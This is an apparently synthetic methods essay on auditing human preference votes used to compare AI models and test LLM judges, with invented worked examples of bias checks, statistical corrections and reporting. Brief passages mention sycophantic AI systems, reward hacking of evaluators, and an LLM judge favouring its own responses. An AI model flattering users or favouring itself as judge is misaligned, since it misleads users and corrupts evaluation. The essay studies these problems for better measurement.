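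The question evaluators answer has to match the claim the researcher wants to make. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, people who chose the sycophantic system were especially likely to say it understood them best. They were not significantly more likely than others to say their chosen system gave the most useful advice. A unanimous vote for such a system would be sound evidence that people want to keep talking to it, but poor evidence that it gives them better advice.

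## How to test the clear-cut subset for shared bias

More votes from the same pool of evaluators won't reveal a bias they share, so a researcher has to compare the clear-cut verdicts with something else. The easiest checks reuse votes already collected. The check that takes the most work is having experts compare the responses with outside evidence.

### Breaking down the votes by group and position

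Cui, Huang and Adel (2025), in *Bias in, Bias out*, measure a group's leaning as the gap between its average label and the average for the whole dataset. If a vote for B counts as 1 and a vote for A as 0, a group that chose B 75% of the time has a gap of 10 points when B received 65% of all votes. This understates how far the group differs from everyone else, because its own votes are part of the overall average. If the group cast half of all the votes, the other evaluators chose B 55% of the time, so the difference between the group and the others is 20 points.

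The groups need to have voted on the same items, or any difference between their results may come from the items. It also helps to code votes by a feature, such as whether the evaluator chose the longer response. A preference for longer responses can favor model A on some items and model B on others, so that its effects cancel out in the gap between models.

This check has to use all the items, not just the clear-cut ones. If every panel included every group, the gap between groups on unanimous items is always zero because all the groups gave the same answer. A clear-cut item is suspect when its whole panel came from one group with a strong leaning. Breaking the results down by group cannot reveal a leaning that all the groups share or the views of a group missing from the pool.

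Researchers can also break down votes by the response's position on the screen. If some evaluators favour the response on the left, their habit produces agreement when everyone saw the same order. When the order was random for each evaluator, it produces disagreement instead, and the left response wins more than half of the votes overall.

### Statistical models of evaluators

A statistical model needs no new votes either. Dawid and Skene published the best-known one in 1979. As Paun, Carpenter and colleagues explain in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (2018), it describes each evaluator by a table of probabilities: how often they vote for A or B when A is really better, and how often when B is. The input is a list of votes, each with its evaluator and item. One way to fit the model is as follows:

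1. Start with the majority label for each item.
2. Estimate each evaluator's error rates against those labels.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label, giving more weight to reliable evaluators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The result can differ from the majority vote. For example, an evaluator who is right 90% of the time might vote for B while two who are each right 60% of the time vote for A. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the odds for B are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4, or a probability of 80%.

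Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, add properties of the item. In their model, the probability of a correct vote is

g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−d × (ability − difficulty)))

where g is the chance of guessing correctly and d is how sharply the item separates able evaluators from less able ones. They tried several models on dental X-rays and on pairs of sentences. Dawid and Skene's model didn't reproduce the pattern of votes, and only models that included item difficulty did.

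Neither model can detect a bias that all evaluators share. In the invented test with 100 trap items, evaluators are right 73% of the time on average. Dawid and Skene's model would estimate about 81%, because it assumes that evaluators' errors are independent given the true label. It therefore counts their shared errors as correct votes.

The difficulty model allows for items that most evaluators get wrong. With no guessing and d = 1, an evaluator with an ability of 2 is right only 12% of the time on an item with a difficulty of 4. A unanimous vote for B could therefore mean that B is better and the item is easy, or that A is better and the item is so difficult that most evaluators get it wrong. Han and colleagues assume in advance that difficulties as high as 4 are very rare, which favours the first explanation.

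Votes alone can't show whether the inferred labels are correct or all reversed, so their direction has to be assumed. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that reversing the true labels and exchanging the matching error rates leaves the expected votes unchanged. Han and colleagues rule out the reversed solution by requiring every evaluator to do better than guessing.

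*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a more general limit for judges who give scores. Suppose long responses are one point worse than we thought, and every judge overrates them by one point more than we thought. The scores and the disagreement between judges would stay the same, so finding the shared error requires outside information or a further assumption.

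Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), for example, assume in *CARE* that quality is the strongest influence the judges share, and that weaker shared influences, such as verbosity, are distortions. Their method reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining LLM judges. But if the judges in a pool respond more strongly to length than to quality, the method would treat length as quality. Where the assumption is doubtful, they suggest using a small set of human-rated items to identify quality.

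### Separating random from systematic error

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a measurement with three kinds of error:

observed label = true label + item error + evaluator error + situational error

Item error comes from a feature of the item that can mislead anyone, evaluator error from a person's stable tendencies, and situational error from passing causes such as tiredness. Averaging over more evaluators shrinks situational error toward zero. It shrinks evaluator error only to the pool's average leaning and doesn't shrink item error, so that leaning and the item error remain as systematic error.

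Repeat votes by the same person help isolate situational error, and having the same people vote on many of the same items reveals stable differences between those people. But the true label and the item error always appear as a sum, so votes can't separate them.

Chew and colleagues' case study used 500 sentence pairs labelled by four annotators, and treated the label that those annotators most often judged valid as true. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an "error", meaning a departure from that consensus. A mistake that all four annotators made would therefore have counted as the truth.

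### Planted items with a known answer

A planted item is a comparison that the researcher mixes in with the real items, already knowing which response is better. Easy planted items only test whether evaluators are paying attention. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, some pairs included a response to a different query, and crowdworkers rated it lower more than 97% of the time. Yet crowdworkers in the same study missed most of the factual errors in assertive responses.

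To test for a shared bias, the researcher has to plant items that contain the feature that might mislead people. For example, one item could pair a hesitant, correct answer with a fluent, confident one that gets a date wrong. Suppose all three evaluators choose the wrong answer on 15 of 50 such items, and about 10% of the real items contain a similar error. If the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, the evaluators unanimously choose the wrong answer for this reason on about 3% of the real items.

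A correct verdict doesn't prove that evaluators noticed the error. The crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in the misplaced responses, although they were supposed to judge facts regardless of the query. They may have formed a poor opinion of the response and then marked it down for everything.

Pairs of contradictory claims can reveal some shared errors even when the researcher doesn't know which claim is true. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked language models to judge such pairs, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models accept both claims, both models must be wrong about whichever claim is false.

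The same idea could work with preference votes. One query might say "The treaty was signed in 1648, right?" and another "The treaty was signed in 1658, right?", each with one response that confirms the date and one that disputes it. If the panel prefers the confirming response both times, at least one verdict favors a false statement. This gives only a minimum count of wrong verdicts, since a panel that consistently favors the wrong date never contradicts itself.

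### Pairs that differ in one feature

Edited pairs measure how much a single feature sways the pool of evaluators. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used pairs that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. A language model rewrote a response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The study compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so that both carried the side effects of rewriting. Three people voted on each of 100 pairs per feature. They chose the sycophantic version about half the time, while LLM judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

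The same method can test for a bias toward confident answers. If the content is equally good, evaluators without this bias should split about evenly or vote for ties. A hundred pairs can reveal only a strong bias, because even if the majority prefers the confident version in 60 of them, the 95% interval runs from 50% to 69%.

Some queries need a long answer, so preferring longer answers is not always a bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which correcting reward models for length more than doubled their failures on queries where people favoured the longer response. *One Bias After Another* (2026) therefore varies the length of answers to school maths questions, where correctness is easy to establish, and tests whether length alone makes a reward model prefer an incorrect answer. Researchers can test people the same way by pairing a short correct answer with a long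 incorrect one.

Edited pairs can miss any feature that the researcher didn't think to edit. They also show a feature's effect only when little else differs, and in real items a large difference in content may outweigh that effect.

### Relabeling a random sample with another pool

A different pool can reveal biases that nobody thought to test for. Suppose a researcher draws 200 clear-cut items at random, and three evaluators from a second pool vote on each without seeing the original verdict. Their majority chooses the other response on 18 items, a reversal rate r of 9%. The Wilson interval, which suits small rates, is

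[r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With r = 0.09, n = 200 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval for the true reversal rate is 5.8% to 13.8%. The second pool would therefore reverse about 58 to 138 verdicts in a clear-cut subset of 1,000 items. Even if it had reversed none of the 200, the true rate could be as high as 1.9%.

Some reversals would happen even if the pools did not differ. If 80% of the original pool preferred the same response on every item, a new panel of three from that pool would reverse about 12% of the unanimous verdicts. At 90%, it would reverse about 3%. The researcher can measure this baseline rate by giving another 200 clear-cut items to new evaluators from the original pool. If they reverse 6 of the 200, the difference between the pools is 6 percentage points, with an interval of about 1 to 11 points.

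When two pools choose opposite winners, as Jha's experts and crowdworkers did on 9.2% of items, the reversal doesn't show which pool is right. Relabeling also can't detect a bias that both pools share.

### Carrying the reversals into the win rate

If model B won 70% of the clear-cut items, it won about 140 of the 200 in the sample and A won 60. Taking the second pool's verdicts as correct,

corrected win rate = (B's original wins − B's wins reversed + A's wins reversed) / 200

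| Pattern of reversals | B's wins reversed | A's wins reversed | B's corrected win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All against B | 18 | 0 | 61% | 56% to 64% |
| About the same share of each model's wins | 13 | 5 | 66% | 62% to 70% |
| The same number for each model | 9 | 9 | 70% | 66% to 74% |

When every reversal goes against B, the researcher can subtract the limits of the reversal rate from 70%. In the other rows, the net change has a standard error of about 2.1 points. The intervals treat the original 70% as exact because the researcher can count it over the whole subset.

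Reversing the same share of each model's wins pulls the win rate toward 50%, because the leading model has more wins to lose. If the second pool instead reverses 9 wins for each model, B's win rate stays at 70%, but by the second pool's verdicts the original pool erred more often when A was better (9 of 60 items, or 15%) than when B was (9 of 140, or 6%). If the original pool had erred about equally often in both cases, the second pool would have reversed about 5 of B's wins and 13 of A's, raising B's win rate to 74%. If clear-cut items make up half of the test, a 9-point fall in the win rate on those items lowers the overall win rate, calculated from majority labels, by 4.5 points.

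To correct a different test that used the same pool, a researcher can use the Rogan–Gladen formula, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to LLM judges:

corrected win rate = (observed win rate + q_A − 1) / (q_A + q_B − 1)

Here q_A is the share of items the pool gave to A among those where A is really better, and q_B is the same for B. If all 18 reversals go against B, q_B is 1 and q_A is 60/78 = 0.77, so the formula gives 61% again. Using these rates on other items assumes that the pool makes the same errors there. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the correction is unstable when the denominator is small. With a denominator of 0.2, a one-point error in the observed win rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected one.

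### Using reward models to choose what to recheck

Reward models can score thousands of items cheaply and flag verdicts that look doubtful. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared eight reward models with the human labels in Anthropic-HH, a widely used preference dataset.

| Reward models that agreed with the human label | Share of the dataset |
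|---|---|
| None | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 37.1% |

Three people then relabelled 40 items from each group. Their majority sometimes reversed a label that none of the models supported, and Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% of these cases to plain mistakes in the original labels. In one case, a user had asked for date ideas other than board games, and the original label favoured a response that suggested board games again.

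A committee like this is good at catching slips, but it may share the pool's bias because developers train reward models on preference data. In a sample of the data behind Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models, when only one response was structured, people chose it 65.5% of the time. On the edited pairs, models preferred the structured response up to 89.5% of the time. If a human panel unanimously picks a worse response because it has a neat list, the committee would probably pick it too.

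Verdicts that a model gives consistently can also be wrong. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), 60% of LLM judges' wrong verdicts were highly consistent, although less consistent verdicts had about eight times the odds of being wrong.

Flagged items should supplement a random sample, and the researcher has to weight each group by its share of the clear-cut subset. Suppose a committee flags 70 of 1,000 clear-cut verdicts. A second pool rechecks all 70 and reverses 35, then rechecks a random 130 of the other 930 and reverses 6. The estimated total is 35 + 930 × 6/130 ≈ 78 reversals, or 7.8%. Without weighting, the 41 reversals among the 200 rechecked items would give 20.5%.

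### Expert checks against outside evidence

An expert can look up a date, run the code or compare a summary with its source. This is the only check in this section that can catch a factual error that every available pool of evaluators overlooks. The expert should not see the votes or the models' names, and should be able to answer that the evidence doesn't settle the matter, which will be true of many preferences about tone and length.

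In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, an expert relabelled 120 items without seeing the crowdworkers' labels. The expert agreed with 78 of 81 unanimous labels (96.3%) and 28 of 39 majority labels on split items (71.8%). The expert therefore reversed 3.7% of the unanimous labels (95% interval 1.3% to 10.3%). The labels recorded whether content was anti-immigrant, so this rate may not carry over to preference votes.

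All three reversals could also have been the expert's mistakes. Afrin and Shihab show that random error in a single outside standard can't be distinguished from an error shared by all the judges. An expert who misjudges 5% of items would wrongly reverse about 10 of 200 correct verdicts. If a second expert independently checks the reversed items and errs equally often, only about one in 20 of the wrong reversals will remain. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two different kinds of evidence, such as an automatic checker and a separate judge, because similar sources may make the same errors.

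Known answers can also help correct a shared error. *Wrong Together* (2026) tested models that simulate people's answers to questions in different countries, and found that 58% of the variance in the models' errors was shared. Corrections estimated from some countries reduced the average error in others from 0.194 to 0.129. Each correction was the same for every model, so the models disagreed as much as before.

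### Data to keep

For these checks, researchers need to keep every vote, not just the majority labels. That includes ties and votes they later exclude, each with an anonymous identifier for the evaluator. Three votes on each of 1,000 items could come from three people or from 300, and without identifiers researchers can't tell which or fit Dawid and Skene's model.

For each vote, the file should also record the evaluator's pool, the version of the instructions and the order in which the two responses appeared. Information about evaluators, such as their expertise, lets researchers compare groups. Cui and colleagues recommend describing the people and procedures in a data statement or datasheet, two standard formats for documenting a dataset.

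If one fixed team votes on all the law questions and another on all the poems, the researcher can't separate the teams' leanings from differences between the topics. Chew and colleagues recommend assigning evaluators to overlapping sets of items and collecting some repeat votes, which they expect to add only a modest cost.

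## What to do with the ambiguous items, and what to report

How a researcher should handle the ambiguous items depends on how the votes are used. In a test of an LLM judge, the majority labels are the answer key, so ambiguous items make poor test questions because they have no settled answer. In a comparison of two models by human preference, the votes are the result rather than an answer key.

### Dropping ambiguous items

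Beigman Klebanov and Beigman argue that benchmarks should include only items on which evaluators agreed. If people were effectively guessing on an item, a system can match the majority label only by luck, so such items add random differences between systems' scores. The researchers would still study the excluded items, which show where the current definition of a category is incomplete. Once a better definition settles an item's label, the item can be added to the benchmark.

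They also recommend publishing an estimate of the remaining noise and ignoring any difference between systems that noise could explain. Their limit of 35 correct answers, for 900 agreed items with up to 125 coin flips, is cautious. The normal approximation, which they allow when there are many noisy items, lowers it to about 16, or 1.8% of the test.

Their argument assumes that the hard items have no correct label yet. They contrast linguistic categories with medical conditions, where even the hardest case presumably has a true diagnosis. Evaluators might disagree about two responses on a rare disease even though one is dangerous. Dropping that item would remove a question that has a correct answer, so asking an expert would be better.

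Zhang and colleagues recommend dropping divisive items from general benchmarks that use an LLM judge. The judge usually picks a winner even when people are divided, so its biases decide the result. They examined the 50 WildBench queries that their reward model rated most divisive, about 5% of the benchmark. In all 21 cases where one model complied and another refused, the judge preferred the response that complied. Eight of the queries were underspecified. In six of those, a model asked the user to clarify, and that response lost five times.

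This is better evidence of the judge's leanings than of the model's ability to find divisive queries. The other 21 queries fitted neither description. The researchers read only the top 50, so we don't know how common such cases are further down the list. The effect on an overall score may also be small. On 1,000 queries, a model that lost all 21 of these and won half of the rest would score about 49%. That could change a close ranking, but it matters more to a developer who uses the benchmark to decide when a model should refuse.

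### How dropping items changes the test

Removing ambiguous items can greatly change a win rate. In the invented 1,000-item example from the first section, keeping only the unanimous items would raise model B's win rate from 70% to 92.7%.

Removing the ambiguous items also changes the mix of topics. In Lv and colleagues' data, kappa was 0.503 for law and 0.348 for the arts. If chance agreement is 50%, these values imply that three experts were unanimous on about 63% of law pairs and 51% of arts pairs. A test that started with 100 pairs on each subject would keep about 63 on law and 51 on the arts, raising law's share from 50% to 55%. Weighting the two subjects equally would correct the mix, but the remaining pairs would still tend to be easier than the ones removed.

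Dropping ambiguous items can remove contested topics almost entirely. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported continued privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48% favoured equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Suppose one response defends the first position, another defends the second, and evaluators vote for the response they agree with. Three evaluators would be unanimous on about 25% of such items and five on about 6%, in both cases by chance.

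The evaluator pool also affects which topics are filtered out. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges. If the rest opposed them, three evaluators drawn from this group would all agree about 41% of the time, nearly always in favour.

Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that filtering out low-agreement items wastes data, and cites evidence that models trained only on high-agreement items can perform worse. In Lv and colleagues' dataset, a unanimity rule would discard 42% of the items.

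### Keeping both subsets

Elangovan and colleagues would instead keep every item and report results separately for each level of agreement. In medicine, for example, they say a machine label that contradicts a firm human consensus can point to a serious fault. Plank lists several earlier studies that scored systems separately by agreement level.

Splitting the test items by evaluator agreement takes almost no extra work if the votes already exist. But majority labels on the ambiguous subset may be close to random, so learning more about a judge on those items requires a score that doesn't depend on one correct label per item.

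### Scoring a judge against the spread of votes

Elangovan and colleagues propose such a score, called binned Jensen–Shannon divergence. It measures how closely a judge's votes resemble the spread of human votes:

1. Sort the items into bins by their most common human vote: A, B or tie.
2. In each bin, pool all the human votes and find the share for each option. Do the same with the judge's votes.
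3. Calculate the divergence between the two sets of shares.
4. Average the results over the bins, weighted by the number of items in each.

Pooling is necessary because three votes are too few to estimate the spread on a single item. If H is the human share for an option, J is the judge's share and M is the average of the two, the divergence in a bin is

½ × sum of H × log₂(H/M) + ½ × sum of J × log₂(J/M)

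where each sum runs over all the options. Identical shares give 0, and shares with no overlap give 1.

Take ten items with five human votes each and no ties. Six items favour B, three of them by 5–0 and three by 3–2, so B has 24 of the 30 votes in that bin. Four items favour A, one by 5–0 and three by 3–2, which gives A 14 of 20 votes. Three judges also vote five times on each item:

| Judge | Votes for B in the first bin | Votes for A in the second bin | Divergence in each bin | Overall score |
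|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the human majority | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 | 0.108 and 0.169 | 0.132 |
| Leans too weakly toward B | 18 of 30 | 14 of 20 | 0.035 and 0 | 0.021 |
| Has the human totals, but on the wrong items | 24 of 30 | 14 of 20 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

In the first bin, the human shares are 0.8 and 0.2, the first judge's are 1 and 0, and the averages are 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is ½ × [0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.1)] + ½ × log₂(1/0.9) = 0.108.

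The first judge gets every majority right but has the worst score, because it never reflects the dissenting votes. The third judge can get a perfect score despite voting 5–0 for A on an item where people voted 5–0 for B. This happens if it votes 4–1 for B on one other item in the bin and 5–0 for B on the remaining four. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that pooling can hide such errors, so they recommend also reporting ordinary agreement at each level of human agreement.

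Their MT-Bench results show why both are needed. People compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responses on 38 items, and two LLM judges then compared the same responses.

| Judge | Matches with the majority, all 38 items | Matches, 11 unanimous items | Divergence, all items | Divergence, unanimous items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 23 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 19 | 7 | 0.13 | 0.28 |

Claude 3 Sonnet has a lower (better) overall divergence but matches fewer human verdicts. Part of the reason is that GPT-4 picked its own response on 74% of the items, while people preferred it on only 53%. With 38 items, the differences could easily be due to chance.

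A larger problem is that the spread of votes includes people's mistakes. If everyone prefers B but mistakenly votes against it one time in five, the votes split 80–20. A judge that always picks B then matches everyone's preference, but its divergence from the votes is still 0.108.

### Letting evaluators accept more than one answer

A forced choice doesn't record whether an evaluator thought another answer was also reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) therefore ask for response sets, in which an evaluator marks every answer that could reasonably apply. In a preference test, an evaluator could mark both "A is better" and "B is better" if the verdict depends on how they read the query.

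A forced choice doesn't record whether an evaluator finds both verdicts reasonable, as two invented pools of evaluators show. In the second pool, evaluators who find both verdicts reasonable pick A or B at random.

| | Only B is reasonable | Only A is reasonable | Either is reasonable | Forced-choice votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool 1 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Pool 2 | 20% | 0% | 80% | 60% |

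The forced-choice votes are the same in both pools, but everyone in pool 2 finds B reasonable and 80% find A reasonable, compared with 60% and 40% in pool 1.

Guerdan and colleagues score a judge by taking the difference between the share of people who include each answer and the judge's share, then squaring the differences and adding them up. Lower scores are better. In pool 1, a judge that marks only B scores 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 and one that marks both answers scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, so the first judge is better. In pool 2, they score 0.64 and 0.04, so the second judge does much better. We cannot tell from forced-choice votes which judge is better.

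Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice votes reveal the response sets only if the instructions cover every case in which more than one answer fits. In a preference test, a tie option can cover these cases if evaluators know to use it whenever either verdict would be reasonable. A tie option without a clear definition is less reliable, because people differ in how readily they use it.

The researchers tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, such as toxicity, fluency and factual consistency. Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by response sets. An earlier version of the study tested eight judges. The judge whose decisions about filtering toxic text best matched people's ranked seventh by forced-choice agreement. When a comment is toxic on one reading but not on another, two judges can recognise both readings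 and still give opposite answers.

The 31% shows only how much forced choice could matter, because it rests on an assumption. The researchers had people's forced choices for these tasks but no human response sets, so they assumed a probability that someone who chose the negative answer, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one. They varied this probability over the range they had measured for the LLM judges, which for the fluency of summaries was 0.1 to 0.53. When it was below about 0.2 to 0.3, choosing judges by one standard measure of the spread of forced-choice votes worked almost as well.

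Response sets may take evaluators more effort, but collecting them for all the data may be unnecessary. In the experiments, 100 ratings collected in both formats were enough to correct the remaining forced-choice data almost as well as complete response sets did.

Chua and colleagues collected a related kind of vote from 20 Malaysian participants. Three participants judged each query, marking each of its three responses as acceptable or not. On 85 of the 107 queries (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. They argue that choosing a single winner would discard these alternatives, and that forced choice can create the consensus it appears to measure.

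The 79% is roughly what chance would produce, given that people accepted a response 625 times out of 963 (65%). If each acceptance were independent at that rate, about 80% of queries would have at least two responses that a majority accepted. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that the responses reflected different viewpoints. On a query about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a practical answer, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

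In a preference test, acceptability votes can supplement the usual comparison but not replace it, because someone may accept both a short answer and a long one and still clearly prefer the short one.

### Variation as part of the truth

Plank uses the term "human label variation" for differences that arise because several answers are plausible or people hold different views, not because of slips of attention. She prefers it to "disagreement", which implies that the answers cannot all be right. Chua and colleagues give the example of the year Malaysia became independent, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. A benchmark that accepts only one of these years marks a defensible answer wrong.

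*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) argues that preserving such variation in preference data is valuable in itself because it reflects the diversity of human values. It offers courts as a model for developers who still need a single decision. Judges rule by majority vote and also publish the dissenting opinions.

They also suggest measuring minority regret, which is how much worse off a minority is with a given model than with the best model for that minority. Suppose 70% of users want detailed answers and 30% want short ones, and an answer is worth 1 to users who get the kind they want and 0.4 to the others. A model that always gives detailed answers has an average value of 0.82 and a minority regret of 0.6. If medium-length answers are worth 0.8 to everyone, a model that always gives them has an average value of 0.80 and a minority regret of 0.2, but a win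 rate would not show this gain for the minority.

In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens (2026) describe combining votes into one label as partly a decision about whose views count. They also note that preserving variation requires richer data and more computation, among other drawbacks, and warn that observed disagreement can reflect confusion and fatigue as well as real differences of perspective.

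The case for preserving variation is therefore strongest when disagreements persist after people vote again. On the items that Abercrombie and colleagues studied, repeat votes suggested that about three quarters of the disagreement between people came from individuals' own inconsistency. If the same were true of a preference test, the spread of votes would mostly be noise. Researchers could collect repeat votes on a sample of items to help decide how much of the spread to preserve.

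### Choosing a method by purpose

To compare models, researchers should base the main win rate on all the items, because dropping ambiguous ones exaggerates the leader's advantage. They can report the subset results alongside it, with a check based on votes that weren't used to sort the items.

Clear-cut items are well suited to testing whether an LLM judge finds the better response. Items that evaluators agree are ties go in a separate group. For the ambiguous items, the researcher can compare the judge's verdicts with the spread of votes or with response sets, and report this result separately.

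If a developer wants to know how a model handles contested requests, they should be kept as a separate test, large enough to report on its own. A win rate would only show which policy is more popular with the evaluators. It is more useful to report how often each model complies, refuses or asks for more information, how often this follows the developer's stated policy, and what share of people find the response acceptable. The choice of evaluators matters most for these requests. Xu and colleagues suggest borrowing from survey research by defining the population first, recruiting to quotas, and weighting the votes if some groups are still underrepresented.

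### What to report

The table is a report for the 1,000-item case, with 95% intervals in brackets. The pool description and the audit results are also invented.

| What to report | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
| Rule | Clear-cut means unanimous; fixed before the vote |
| Votes per item | 3 |
| Evaluator pool | 120 crowdworkers, each voting on 25 items |
| Ties | No tie option |
| Agreement | Fleiss' kappa of 0, with votes coded by model |
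| Subset sizes | 370 clear-cut items, 630 ambiguous |
| B's win rate on all items | 70.0% by votes (68% to 72%); 78.4% by majority labels (76% to 81%) |
| B's win rate on clear-cut items | 92.7% by either method (90% to 95%) |
| B's win rate on ambiguous items | 56.7% by votes (55% to 58%); 70.0% by majority labels (66% to 73%) |
| Difference between subsets, by votes | 36 points (33 to 39) |
| Same difference, using votes left out of the sorting | 0 points (−5 to 5) |
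| Estimated noise | All 370 unanimous votes could be due to chance |
| Audit of clear-cut verdicts | New panels from the same pool reversed 39 of 150 (26%); expert panels reversed 45 of another 150 (30%); difference of 4 points (−6 to 14) |

The intervals treat items as independent, which is reasonable only if each item has its own query and no evaluator has much influence on the total. If several items share a query, the researcher should resample whole queries instead of individual items.

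Reporting only the subset win rates would mislead readers into thinking that B nearly always wins when the better response is clear. The gap between the subsets disappears when the win rate comes from votes that were not used for sorting, and new panels from the same pool reversed about a quarter of the unanimous verdicts. The audit found no clear difference between the groups in how often experts reversed the verdict, though with 150 items per group it could have missed a difference of 10 points. The researcher should therefore lead with B's 70% share of all votes and explain that sorting alone can account for the 36-point gap.
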